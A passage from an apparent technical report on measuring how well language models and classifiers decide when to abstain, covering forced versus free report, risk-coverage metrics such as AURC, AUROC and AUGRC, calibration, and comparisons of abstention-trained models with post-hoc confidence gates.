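The gap doesn't show how many errors the gate missed. A gate can be right nearly every time it withholds an answer and still let most errors through. Bamboogle, one of the seven sets, has only 125 questions, so its published percentages are enough to recover the counts. Qwen3-8B answered 107 questions and got 60 right. It abstained on the other 18, and only 1 of its forced answers to those was right. So 17 of its 18 abstentions were justified, but the gate caught only 17 of the 64 wrong answers. Its error capture rate was 0.27, its correct-answer retention was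 0.98 and its J was 0.25.

Park and colleagues conclude that the abstentions reflect "genuine uncertainty about evidence sufficiency". The result fits that reading, but also a simpler one. When a search returns the wrong passages, the model's answer is likely to be wrong, and the model can detect that the passages don't contain an answer. A gate that only checked whether the passages seemed to contain an answer could produce much of the gap. Such a gate might be unable to identify which answers are wrong when the passages are good, or when there are no passages.

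### Free and forced report in memory research

Psychologists faced this problem earlier in studies of human memory. A witness who says little and makes no mistakes may have a good memory, or may have a poor one but know which few details to trust. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) separate these possibilities by comparing forced report, where people must answer every question, with free report, where they may withhold answers.

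In their model, a person first retrieves a best candidate answer, then estimates the probability that it is right (monitoring), and then compares that probability with a threshold that depends on the payoffs (control). Retrieval corresponds to the generator, while monitoring and control make up the gate. The person follows Chow's rule for answering, but with the person's own estimate in place of the true p.

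They use "accuracy" to mean the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and "quantity" to mean the share of all questions answered correctly, which AI benchmarks call accuracy. The two are equal under forced report, where every question must be answered.

Koriat and Goldsmith found that people can report much more accurately by withholding answers, though this usually reduces quantity. Both effects depend on the incentive to be accurate and on how well people monitor their own answers. In experiments they published in 1994, when a wrong answer lost as much as a right one earned, the option to withhold raised accuracy by 19 percentage points and lowered quantity by only 3. Other participants stood to lose all their winnings if they gave a single wrong answer. Their accuracy was another 15 points higher, but their quantity was 13 points lower, and a quarter of them made no errors.

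A simulation in the 1996 paper shows why further gains in accuracy sacrifice more correct answers. It assumes that a person's answers are spread evenly over eleven levels of confidence from 0 to 1, and that confidence is perfectly calibrated, so 60% of the answers held with 0.6 confidence are right. If forced to answer everything, the person gets 50% right. Withholding answers held with less than 0.5 confidence raises accuracy to 75% and lowers quantity to 41%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases accuracy to 90% but lowers quantity to 25%, a larger drop because most of the additional answers withheld are right, while most of those below 0.5 are wrong.

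A J well below 1 does not prove bad judgement. At a threshold of 0.7, the simulated person has a J of only 0.51, despite being perfectly calibrated and always following the rule. The person is right to withhold answers that each have a 60% chance of being correct, but six in ten of those answers turn out to be correct, and withholding them lowers correct-answer retention. When Koriat and Goldsmith instead made confidence unrelated to correctness, withholding answers reduced quantity and left accuracy at 50%, just as random withholding does.

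Comparing free with forced report also resolved a puzzle about memory tests. Eyewitness researchers had found that people were more accurate when recalling events freely than when answering directed questions or choosing from options. Laboratory researchers, however, had found that people remembered more when they could choose from options. People could usually leave things out of recall tests but had to answer every item on choice tests. When Koriat and Goldsmith gave both groups the option to withhold answers, the difference in accuracy virtually disappeared, so recall's apparent advantage had come from that option.

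### Is the forced answer the one that was withheld?

All these calculations treat the forced answer as the answer that the gate withheld, but a request to guess may change what the model says. I-CALM makes this request in advance, with a prompt that tells the model to add its best guess in the same response if it says "I don't know". The model therefore decides whether to abstain when it can still guess afterward, and it writes the guess right after writing that it doesn't know.

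The published rates let us calculate how many questions each model got right, counting both first-stage answers and forced guesses. If the prompts changed only the decision to abstain, the numbers within each row of this table would be the same.

| Right answers among all candidates | "I don't know" allowed | Confidence requested | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 48% | 46% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 56% | 54% |
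| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 30% | 27% |

The differences are small, but they go in the same direction in all three models and they affect J. When a withheld guess changes from right to wrong, the abstention counts as a caught error instead of a lost right answer. If Llama had given the same first-stage answers under I-CALM, but its forced guesses had been good enough to keep the total at 30%, its J would have been 0.39 instead of 0.49. That is still well above the confidence cut-off's 0.275, but the gain over the cut-off would be nearly halved. Llama's lower selective risk under I-CALM doesn't depend on the forced guesses, so some of the improvement is real.

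The problem is clearer in a test of the five principles, in which Zong and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini each principle alone and left the payoffs and the request for confidence unchanged. With only "Do not make assumptions without evidence", the model's selective risk was 36.5%, slightly worse than the 35.5% with all five. Coverage, which can be worked out from the total points earned, was about 56% in both cases. But the error rate over all candidates was 61.4%, compared with 55.0% with all five, and nearly all of the additional errors were in the forced guesses. Only about 6% of the forced guesses were right with the one principle, compared with about 20% with all five. J therefore rises from 0.44 to about 0.59 even though the user receives slightly worse answers. An instruction to avoid unsupported assumptions conflicts with a request to guess, so the model may have guessed badly or declined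 a second time.

Not every change of wording has this effect. When the researchers paraphrased a prompt for GPT-4o mini without changing its meaning, the error rate over all candidates stayed at about 62%.

One remedy is to collect the forced answers in a separate run. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models this way. The researchers let each model answer or abstain, then repeated the questions it had abstained on, using a prompt that required an answer. They then estimated the rank correlation between a model's probability of abstaining on a question and its probability of getting it wrong. They call this the Refusal Index, though it measures what this report calls abstention. Random withholding gives an index of 0, and the running example's gate would score about 0.75.

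To check the index, Pan and colleagues also sampled 100 replies to each question and measured how well the frequency of abstention separated right answers from wrong ones. This measure correlated with the index at 0.85, which suggests that two runs provide most of the information about decisions to abstain that 100 samples would. But the correlation doesn't establish that the forced answers match the ones the models would have given without being forced.

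Repeated samples could test more directly whether asking a model to guess changes how accurate its answers are. Given the same prompt, a model will often answer a question in some samples and abstain in others. An evaluator can compare the model's voluntary answers with its forced answers to the same question. If the forced answers are right less often, the request to guess is making the generator look worse and the gate look better. This comparison isn't possible for questions on which the model always abstains.

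An evaluator can also force an answer to every question, including those the model chose to answer, and check how often the forced and voluntary answers agree. A study of stated thresholds, discussed later, does this kind of check. Close agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because models usually choose to answer easier questions, and their answers to those are less likely to change. When comparing several prompts, the evaluator can grade all the gates against one set of forced answers from a neutral prompt, so that a prompt can't raise its J by making the forced answers worse.

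Another solution, used by memory researchers, is to collect the answers before the decisions to abstain. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* describes a test called the Quantity–Accuracy Profile, which has 60 general-knowledge questions with five options each. People first answer every question and rate their confidence. They then see the questions and their answers again, without the ratings, and decide which answers to report. The researcher therefore grades the same answer that the person chose to report or withhold.

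The same procedure would work for a language model, but it would test a gate that is applied to a finished answer. Some gates act earlier, as when a model abstains because it doesn't recognise a name in the question, before it has produced an answer. No particular answer was withheld in that case, so a forced answer can only estimate what the generator would have produced. That estimate still helps in deciding whether to remove the gate, since the model would then answer those questions. For that decision, the best prompt for collecting forced answers is the one the system would use without its gate.

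## How can gates be compared when the models behind them differ?

J describes a gate at a single coverage, so it depends partly on the choice of threshold. To avoid this, researchers plot selective risk against coverage for every threshold, which produces a risk-coverage curve.

### Drawing a risk-coverage curve

A system might produce ten candidate answers, six right and four wrong. Sorted from the highest confidence score to the lowest, the wrong ones might come 4th, 7th, 9th and 10th. At a very high threshold, the system gives only the first answer. As the threshold is lowered, the system gives the others one at a time, and each step adds a point to the curve.

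| Coverage | Latest answer let in | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | right | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | right | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | wrong | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 50% | right | 1 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 60% | right | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 70% | wrong | 2 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 80% | right | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 90% | wrong | 3 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| 100% | wrong | 4 | 4/10 = 0.40 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, 0.189. Lower is better, and only the order of the scores affects it.

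Random withholding doesn't change selective risk on average, so a gate that ranked these answers at random would have an average AURC of 0.40. A perfect gate would rank all six right answers first, so its risk would stay at 0 up to 60% coverage and then rise to 0.40, for an AURC of 0.113.

Geifman and colleagues derived a formula for the perfect gate on a large test. If the generator's error rate is r, the gate makes no errors until coverage reaches 1 − r, and every answer after that is wrong. Once it has let in wrong answers amounting to a share x of all questions, its selective risk is x/(1 − r + x). Integrating this from x = 0 to x = r gives

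AURC of a perfect gate ≈ r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With r = 0.4 the formula gives 0.094, a little below the 0.113 above because ten answers make for coarse steps.

These two reference points show that AURC depends on both the generator and the gate. A model that is wrong 4% of the time and has a random gate has an AURC of 0.040. A model that is wrong 30% of the time and has a perfect gate has an AURC of 0.30 + 0.70 × ln 0.70 = 0.050, which is worse even though its gate is better.

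### Subtracting the perfect gate

Geifman and colleagues proposed a correction, excess AURC, which subtracts the perfect gate's AURC from the measured one. For the ten answers, excess AURC is 0.189 − 0.113 = 0.076. A perfect gate scores 0 behind any generator, including the 30% model.

The correction removes the model's effect only for a perfect gate, whose excess is always zero. A random gate's excess is r minus the perfect gate's AURC, or −(1 − r) ln(1 − r), which still depends on the model's error rate r. It is 0.250 for the model with 30% errors and 0.039 for the model with 4%. A random gate behind the more accurate model therefore scores better than the informative gate in the ten-answer example.

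Cattelan and Silva (2023) rescale the excess so that a perfect gate scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The generator can still influence the scores in between, as it can with the next measure.

### Comparing right answers with wrong ones

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The ten answers form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer has the higher score in 20 of them, so AUROC is 0.83. A random gate gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1, whatever the generator's error rate.

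AUROC is the closest of these measures to a score for the gate alone. But Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* that AUROC can rise when a model gets worse. They trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, then altered its results on the 10,000 test images by turning its least confident right answers into wrong ones. The altered results were no more accurate than the originals at any threshold. With 300 answers changed, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3%, but AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981. AURC correctly worsened, from 0.0044 to 0.0061.

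The same thing happens in the ten-answer example if the eighth answer, the least confident of the right ones, becomes wrong.

| | Original answers | Eighth answer now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 6 | 5 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.189 | 0.222 |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.076 | 0.045 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that AUROC, along with excess AURC, is meaningless when the underlying models differ, and that it rewards developers for making a model less accurate. That seems too strong. In the altered network, a low score is a more reliable sign of an error, and AUROC correctly reflects this. But the scores haven't changed. The generator now fails on the questions where its confidence was already low, so its errors are easier for the gate to detect. A difference in AUROC between two models may therefore mean that one has a better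 gate, or that its errors are easier to detect. A strong model that has stopped making obvious mistakes could have a lower AUROC for that reason alone.

Gates are easier to compare when the generators are equally accurate. Ding and colleagues prove that, in this case, one system's risk-coverage curve is at least as good as the other's everywhere if and only if its ROC curve is too. If the curves cross, measures based on them, such as AUROC, can still disagree about which system is better.

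### The weight of a confident error

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection to AURC, which concerns how heavily it weights high-confidence errors. Such an error counts at nearly every coverage, and at low coverage it makes up a large share of the few answers included. Zhou and colleagues derived the resulting weights. On a test of 1,000 questions, the most confident answer, if wrong, adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the confidence ranking.

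This weighting can put a system ahead of one with both higher accuracy and higher AUROC. Suppose one system gets eight of ten questions right, and its two errors are its most confident and least confident answers. A second system gets seven right, and its errors rank 4th, 5th and 7th in confidence. The second system is less accurate and has a slightly lower AUROC, 0.48 against 0.50, but its AURC is better, at 0.24 against 0.30.

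Traub and colleagues' alternative is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. It replaces selective risk with the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, which is 16% in the running example. Averaging it over every coverage gives AUGRC, which has an exact formula. If A is the generator's accuracy,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × A(1 − A) + ½(1 − A)².

The first term is the penalty for ranking wrong answers above right ones, and the second is the score a perfect gate would get. The ten answers score 1/6 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.12. Raising either accuracy or AUROC while holding the other fixed always improves AUGRC. Of the two systems compared above, the better one gets the lower AUGRC, 0.100 against 0.155.

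To see whether the choice of measure matters in practice, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, first by AURC and then by AUGRC. The top three changed on five of the six datasets. Each ranking was stable when they resampled the test data, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes. On CIFAR-10, one confidence score moved from eighth place to third. It had a more accurate classifier and a higher AUROC than a rival score, but a worse AURC because of a few very confident errors out of 446. Those errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled images, so AURC may have penalised the model heavily for faults in the test.

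*The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026) found the same sensitivity when testing whether a second model helps to decide which labels on stretches of text to trust. It reports that excess AURC depends mostly on the order of the most confident items, and that several evaluation choices had reversed one of its conclusions before the researchers corrected those choices. One way of combining confidence signals looked worse whenever the researchers added another signal, even pure noise.

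Whether AURC's weighting is a flaw depends on how the system will be used. Someone who wants only the most confident answer out of every ten should prefer the second system above, because the first system's most confident answer is wrong. AURC gives that 10% coverage level as much influence as any other. A developer who expects to answer most questions has little reason to care how the model ranks its most confident answers.

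AUGRC does not isolate the gate either, since Traub and colleagues require a measure to reflect both the classifier and its confidence score. The model with 4% errors and a random gate has an AUGRC of 0.020, which is still better than the 0.045 of the model with 30% errors and a perfect gate. Subtracting the second term of the formula leaves (1 − AUROC) × A(1 − A), which also depends on accuracy.

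### Ranking and calibration

All these measures concern ranking, which is different from calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right.

Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for selecting which answers to give. Suppose the model in the running example assigned a confidence of 0.6 to all 1,000 answers. It gets 600 right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold can only release all the answers or withhold them all. Choosing among the tied answers at random gives an AURC of 0.40.

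Conversely, calibration can get worse while the ranking of answers stays the same. Suppose we divide a model's well-calibrated confidence scores by ten. The scores now imply that nearly every answer is probably wrong, so they are badly calibrated. But the answers keep the same order, so the risk-coverage curve, AUROC and AUGRC don't change.

Calibration still matters when a gate's threshold is fixed. Under Chow's rule with t = 0.75, dividing the scores by ten would make the gate withhold every answer. An operator could undo this by dividing the threshold by ten as well. Changing the threshold can't fix poor ranking, because no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones if the scores don't rank the right ones higher.

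The most common way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores behind a model's probabilities by a constant. With more than two possible answers, this can occasionally change how questions rank by the model's top probability. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives an example with three options, where the top probability is 0.576 on one question and 0.512 on another. Dividing the raw scores by 3 changes these to 0.411 and 0.428, so the second question now ranks higher. Such swaps need a particular pattern of scores, and Rabanser and Papernot expect them to have little effect.

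Temperature scaling can still improve selection, as measured by AUROC, in some models, according to *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), a study of 523 image classifiers. The classifiers whose AUROC improved were not necessarily the same ones whose calibration improved.

Some published measures combine calibration with how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a better Brier score doesn't by itself show better calibration, because the score also reflects this separation.

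### Comparing systems at the same coverage

The area under a curve can't be used to evaluate a model that was trained to abstain. Such a model has no threshold to vary, so its results are a single point on the graph.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate why two such points are hard to compare. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first is wrong on only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it is also right on only 4.95%, compared with 72%. The second model might do just as well as the first if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

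If at least one system has an adjustable threshold, an evaluator can compare the systems at matched coverage. Suppose a trained model answers 70% of the questions. The evaluator sets the other system's threshold so that it also answers 70%, then compares their selective risks. Zong and colleagues took this precaution in the I-CALM experiment. Without it, a method could have looked better just because it answered fewer questions.

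Two trained models with different coverages are harder to match. An outside threshold can make the one that answers more often withhold more, which extends its point into a curve towards lower coverage. Raising a model's coverage means forcing answers that it withheld, with all the problems of forced answers.

Matching coverage removes differences in how often the systems abstain, but not differences in their answers. The system in the running example and the system with 771 right answers and a random gate both have a selective risk of 22.9% at 70% coverage. A lower risk at matched coverage could therefore come from the generator or the gate. Zhang and colleagues divide the difference in risk exactly into a part due to the generator and a part due to the gate. The next section applies their method to models trained to abstain.

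### How far real systems fall short of perfect ordering

A perfect gate also gives a standard for judging one system on its own. Rabanser and Papernot define the selective-classification gap at a given coverage as the accuracy a perfect gate would achieve minus the accuracy the system achieves. In the running example, these are 85.7% and 77.1%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. Averaging the gap over all coverages gives excess AURC again.

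Not all of the gap is the gate's fault. Rabanser and Papernot prove that five sources of error together set an upper limit on it:

- noise in the questions themselves, where even the best possible predictor would sometimes be wrong;
- the generator's failure to match that best possible predictor;
- ranking error, which is the accuracy lost by accepting a different set of answers from the ones most likely to be right;
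- chance variation in a finite test;
- practical problems such as incomplete training, or a change in the data after training.

Ranking error is the part that a better gate could remove. The perfect gate ranks answers by whether they turned out to be right, whereas a real gate can at best rank them by their probability of being right. Suppose those probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a gate ranks the answers in exactly that order. Its ranking error is 0, but its AUROC is only 0.83 and its excess AURC is about 0.10. If every answer had the same 60% chance of being right, no gate could beat random withholding. So a low AUROC, like a low J, doesn't prove bad judgement, because the questions may provide little information for telling right answers from wrong ones.

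Rabanser and Papernot tested the main sources of the gap separately, mostly with image classifiers. On two image datasets, larger networks came closer to perfect ordering than a small one. The gap was larger for images on which human labellers disagreed. It also grew as the researchers corrupted the test images more severely, and when a system for detecting cancer in tissue images received data from a different hospital. A later section covers how such changes in data affect a gate that once worked.

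They also compared ways of computing confidence. Temperature scaling consistently reduced calibration error but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five networks trained from different starting points narrowed the gap most. Averaging changes how the answers rank by confidence, but it also changes the answers themselves, so the smaller gap is not due only to a better gate.

One way to look for ranking error is to train a small second network to predict the first one's mistakes. If it predicts them better than the first network's own confidence does, the first network contains information about its errors that its confidence score doesn't reflect. On CIFAR-10, this test showed little room for improvement. On harder datasets, it showed considerable room to improve ordinary confidence scores, but little for the averaged networks. Failing to find an improvement is weaker evidence than finding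 one, because a different second network might have succeeded.

Their experiments with language models are preliminary. They used two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, on two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. The confidence score was the probability the model assigned to the first token (piece of text) of its answer.

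| | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Random gate's excess AURC | Excess as a share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU** | | | | |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |
| **ARC-Challenge** | | | | |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |

Rabanser and Papernot report the figures in the first two columns and conclude that greater capacity reduces the gap. The last two columns follow from the formula for a random gate. The larger model's excess AURC is lower by about as much as it would be with a random gate, which suggests that the improvement comes from better answers. There is no evidence in these results that the larger model's confidence was better at picking out its errors.

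They also split the MMLU questions by how far people and language models agreed on the answers. For the smaller model, excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. A random gate's excess averages at most 0.368 at any accuracy, so on the noisiest questions the confidence score was at most about 14% of the way from a random gate to a perfect one in excess AURC.

### When the mixed number is the right one

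The argument for choosing which system to deploy by a single score also supports AURC. In Ding and colleagues' example, a developer who picked the altered CIFAR-10 network for its higher AUROC would get more errors. The system with 4% errors and a random gate may also be a sensible choice, since its gate has few errors to catch.

But AURC and AUGRC average over every coverage, and a deployed system usually operates at only one. If the buyer knows the threshold t that suits the job, there is a more direct calculation. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gives a right answer 1 − t points, an error −t and an abstention 0, which is Chow's rule on a different scale. The average score per question is then

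coverage × (1 − selective risk − t).

At t = 0.75, the model with 4% errors scores 0.96 − 0.75 = 0.21 if it answers everything. The model with 30% errors and a perfect gate answers 70% of the questions, all correctly, and scores 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175. At t = 0.9, the second system leads by 0.07 to 0.06. They tie at t ≈ 0.87, where an error loses 6.5 times as much as a right answer gains. Both AURC and AUGRC are better for the first system, so choosing by either metric would be wrong for a buyer who needs a t above 0.87.

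Other buyers start from a maximum error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) studies software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, the patterns of fragments recorded by a laboratory instrument. A wrong identification could delay the diagnosis of a metabolic disease. The user sets a tolerable error rate and the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. A procedure then uses a separate set of labelled examples to find the threshold with the highest coverage that meets both limits. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as those examples.

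The study also found that the best confidence score depends on what counts as an error. The software first predicts a molecule's structural features and then uses them to rank candidate molecules. Uncertainty about the features was a poor guide to whether the top candidate was right, but it was the best score when the aim was to predict the features accurately. Two gates are therefore comparable only if the evaluator grades both models' answers in the same way.

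### Which measure answers which question

The cleanest way to compare two gates is to have both score the same answers. This is possible when the gates are separate from the models, because each gate can score the other system's answers. Any difference in AUROC, AURC or AUGRC then comes from the gates. A gate trained into a model can't be moved to another system, so the comparison has to rely on measures that the generator can influence.

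| Question | Measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which system should we deploy, given the cost of an error? | Penalised score at that cost | It doesn't show which part needs work |
| Which system makes fewer errors when both answer the same share of questions? | Selective risk at matched coverage | A better generator can hide a worse gate |
| Which system is better overall if nobody knows the threshold yet? | AUGRC, or AURC if errors among the surest answers matter most | Both average over coverages that nobody may use |
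| Which confidence score is better at separating right answers from wrong ones? | AUROC, reported with accuracy | Some generators make errors that are easier to spot |
| How much would perfect ordering improve this system? | Excess AURC, or the gap at one coverage | Some of the errors may be impossible to foresee |
| Can a user take the stated probabilities at face value? | Calibration error | Good calibration can come with useless ranking |

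## Does training a model to abstain improve its judgement of when to answer?

A model trained to abstain usually makes fewer errors than the model it started from. But training changes both the answers and the decisions to withhold them, so the improvement could come from either or both.

### How developers train abstention

The older method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of the replies they want. R-Tuning, introduced in 2024, applies it to abstention. Developers test the model on training questions and use the results to decide which replies should express doubt. For their version of R-Tuning in *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 replies to each question and made "I don't know" the target reply if none was right. Zhang and colleagues used another version, in which every target reply gives the reference answer, followed by "I am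 sure" if the model had got the question right and "I am unsure" if it had not. They count "unsure" as an abstention.

These labels describe what the model knew before training, so they can go out of date as it learns. The model may also learn to abstain on many questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the factual questions in CRAG, then tested it on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The original model solved 83% of the problems. After R-Tuning, it abstained on 91% and solved 2.4%.

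Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels of this kind. In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues' own method, the model writes several replies to each question, and a second model grades them. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes replies that score above the average for their question more likely and those below it less likely. If the replies to a question are all wrong answers and abstentions, the model learns to abstain more on such questions. If right answers bring the average above 0, it learns to abstain less.

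On CRAG, with search results supplied, the original Llama got 48.8% of the questions right and 43.5% wrong, and abstained on the rest. After TruthRL training, it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, so selective risk, the share of attempted answers that were wrong, fell from 47% to 26%. The generator almost certainly improved, because the original model could have reached 56.6% by answering every question only if practically all the answers it withheld were right.

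Wei and colleagues credit the gain to the gate, arguing that the model had got better at recognising the limits of its knowledge. On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time, compared with only 24% on all questions, so it was not abstaining at random. But a test made of questions that the model can't answer doesn't show how many right answers the gate withholds elsewhere, or whether a confidence score from the original model would have picked out the same questions.

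### Scoring confidence afterwards

The alternative is a gate outside the model that acts on a confidence score. Zhang and colleagues compare four such scores:

- token probability, the average log-probability that the model assigned to the pieces of text in its final answer;
- P(True), for which the model sees the question and its own answer in a new prompt and judges whether the answer is true, so that the score is the probability it gives to "True" as against "False";
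- semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly;
- a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations (its hidden states) whether an answer is right.

For semantic entropy, the model gives ten more replies, and those that mean the same thing are grouped together. The entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the replies, and lower entropy means higher confidence. Ten replies of "Canberra" give 0, while eight of "Canberra" and two of "Sydney" give 0.50.

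Semantic entropy requires many extra replies to every question. A probe adds almost no computation once it is running, but someone must first fit it on answers already marked right or wrong.

### Splitting the risk

To find out where a trained model's advantage comes from, Zhang and colleagues compare it with its starting model question by question. Suppose that the starting model gets W of N questions wrong when it answers them all. Errors can then disappear in two ways. Training can correct wrong answers, though it may also spoil some right ones. Let K be the number corrected minus the number spoiled, among the questions that the trained model answers. The system can also withhold answers that the starting model got wrong. Let D be the number of those. The errors that remain are

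W − K − D.

At coverage c the system answers cN questions, so dividing by cN gives

selective risk = (W/N) / c − K/(cN) − [(1 − c)/c] × D/[(1 − c)N].

The first term depends only on the starting model's error rate and the coverage. K/(cN) is answering ability, the net gain in right answers as a share of the questions answered. D/[(1 − c)N] is distinguishing ability, the share of withheld answers that were wrong. If two systems share a starting model and have the same coverage, any difference in their risk comes from these two abilities.

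In the example of 1,000 questions, the gate withholds 300 answers, 240 of them wrong, so distinguishing ability is 0.80. With no change to the answers, the risk is

0.4/0.7 − 0 − (0.3/0.7) × 0.80 = 0.229.

Now suppose training corrects a net 40 of the 700 answers given, while the gate withholds the same 300 questions as before. Answering ability becomes 40/700 = 0.057, and risk falls from 22.9% to 17.1% with no contribution from the gate. To reach 17.1% with the old generator, the gate would have to withhold 280 wrong answers among its 300, a distinguishing ability of 93%.

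### A trained gate against a confidence score

Zhang and colleagues applied the split to TruthRL, running the training themselves on three models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers. They used three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA) and did not let the models search. For each of the nine combinations of model and question set, they set the thresholds on the starting model's confidence scores so that its coverage matched TruthRL's. The table gives the averages.

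| | Answering ability | Distinguishing ability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 5.1% | 84.3% |
| Starting model, token probability | 0% | 59.5% |
| Starting model, P(True) | 0% | 74.8% |
| Starting model, semantic entropy | 0% | 84.6% |

Withholding answers at random would score about 55% for distinguishing ability, because that is the starting models' average error rate, calculated from the published figures. Token probability is therefore barely better than chance. A likely reason is that these models reason before they answer, and token probability is measured only on the final answer. By then the reasoning has often settled on an answer, so the model can give a wrong one with as much certainty as a right one.

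TruthRL chooses when to answer far better than chance, but semantic entropy does equally well. The two were within 1.4 percentage points of each other in all nine combinations, and semantic entropy was ahead in six. TruthRL still had the lower average risk, 26.9% against 31.3%. Its better answers gave it an advantage of about 5.0 points, which semantic entropy's slightly better choices of when to answer reduced by 0.7.

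So Wei and colleagues are right that the trained model can tell which questions are beyond it. But the starting model's answers already contained about as much information on this, since semantic entropy uses only those answers. Training did reduce the computation needed to use that information, because TruthRL decides in a single reply, while semantic entropy takes ten extra ones. A developer who can't spare the computation for those replies, and has no labelled answers for fitting a probe, might reasonably prefer to let the trained model decide when to abstain.

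The split is limited because it judges a withheld answer by what the starting model would have said. In the running example, the starting model would have got 60 of the 300 withheld questions right. If the trained model would now get 90 right, only 210 of its withheld answers, or 70%, would be wrong, but the split would still report 80%. It would also leave the 30 additional right answers out of answering ability. The split can also underrate the gate. If training turns a right answer into a wrong one and the gate withholds it, the gate has made the correct decision, but the split counts a lost right answer.

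Zhang and colleagues found that training for accuracy alone raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points. If TruthRL's training had a similar effect on the questions the model declines to answer, its true distinguishing ability is a few points below 84.3%, which strengthens the case that it decides when to answer no better than semantic entropy does. Forcing the trained model to answer those questions would test this, though the usual doubts about forced answers would apply.

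### Training for accuracy, then selecting

If the advantage of abstention training comes mostly from better answers, a developer could train the model for accuracy directly and filter its answers afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call this approach TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They train the model with GRPO, giving 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so abstaining scores no better than a wrong answer. They then compute a confidence score for each answer and withhold those that score below a threshold.

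The table compares TAPS with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a 2026 method that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. Each row shows the average selective risk at the coverage of the abstention-trained model named in the first column.

| Abstention training | Its own risk | Starting model, semantic entropy | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
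| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

In these tests, models trained to abstain with R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than their starting models did with semantic entropy. Among the abstention-trained models, TruthRL was the strongest competitor to TAPS. Zhang and colleagues trained three versions of TruthRL, with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining, and made 27 comparisons with TAPS using a probe. TAPS had the lower risk in 17 of them, and its average risk was 1.5 points lower.

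The results behind that average differed greatly between models. On Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model, TAPS with a probe beat TruthRL in all nine comparisons, by an average of 5 points. On the other two models it won 8 of 18, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. With semantic entropy instead of a probe, TAPS's average risk was 0.9 points higher. The three versions of TruthRL also behaved much alike, so the 27 comparisons are closer to nine independent ones. TAPS is about as good as the best abstention training on the two non-reasoning models and clearly better on the reasoning model, but one reasoning model is too few to establish that reasoning makes the difference.

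After accuracy training, every model gave more right answers, but AUROC often fell, especially for Llama with scores other than the probe. The probe was less affected, probably because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new one to each trained model. AUROC may have fallen, as it did with Ding and colleagues' altered image classifier, because of a change in which answers were wrong rather than worse confidence scores. AURC improved in 28 of 36 cases.

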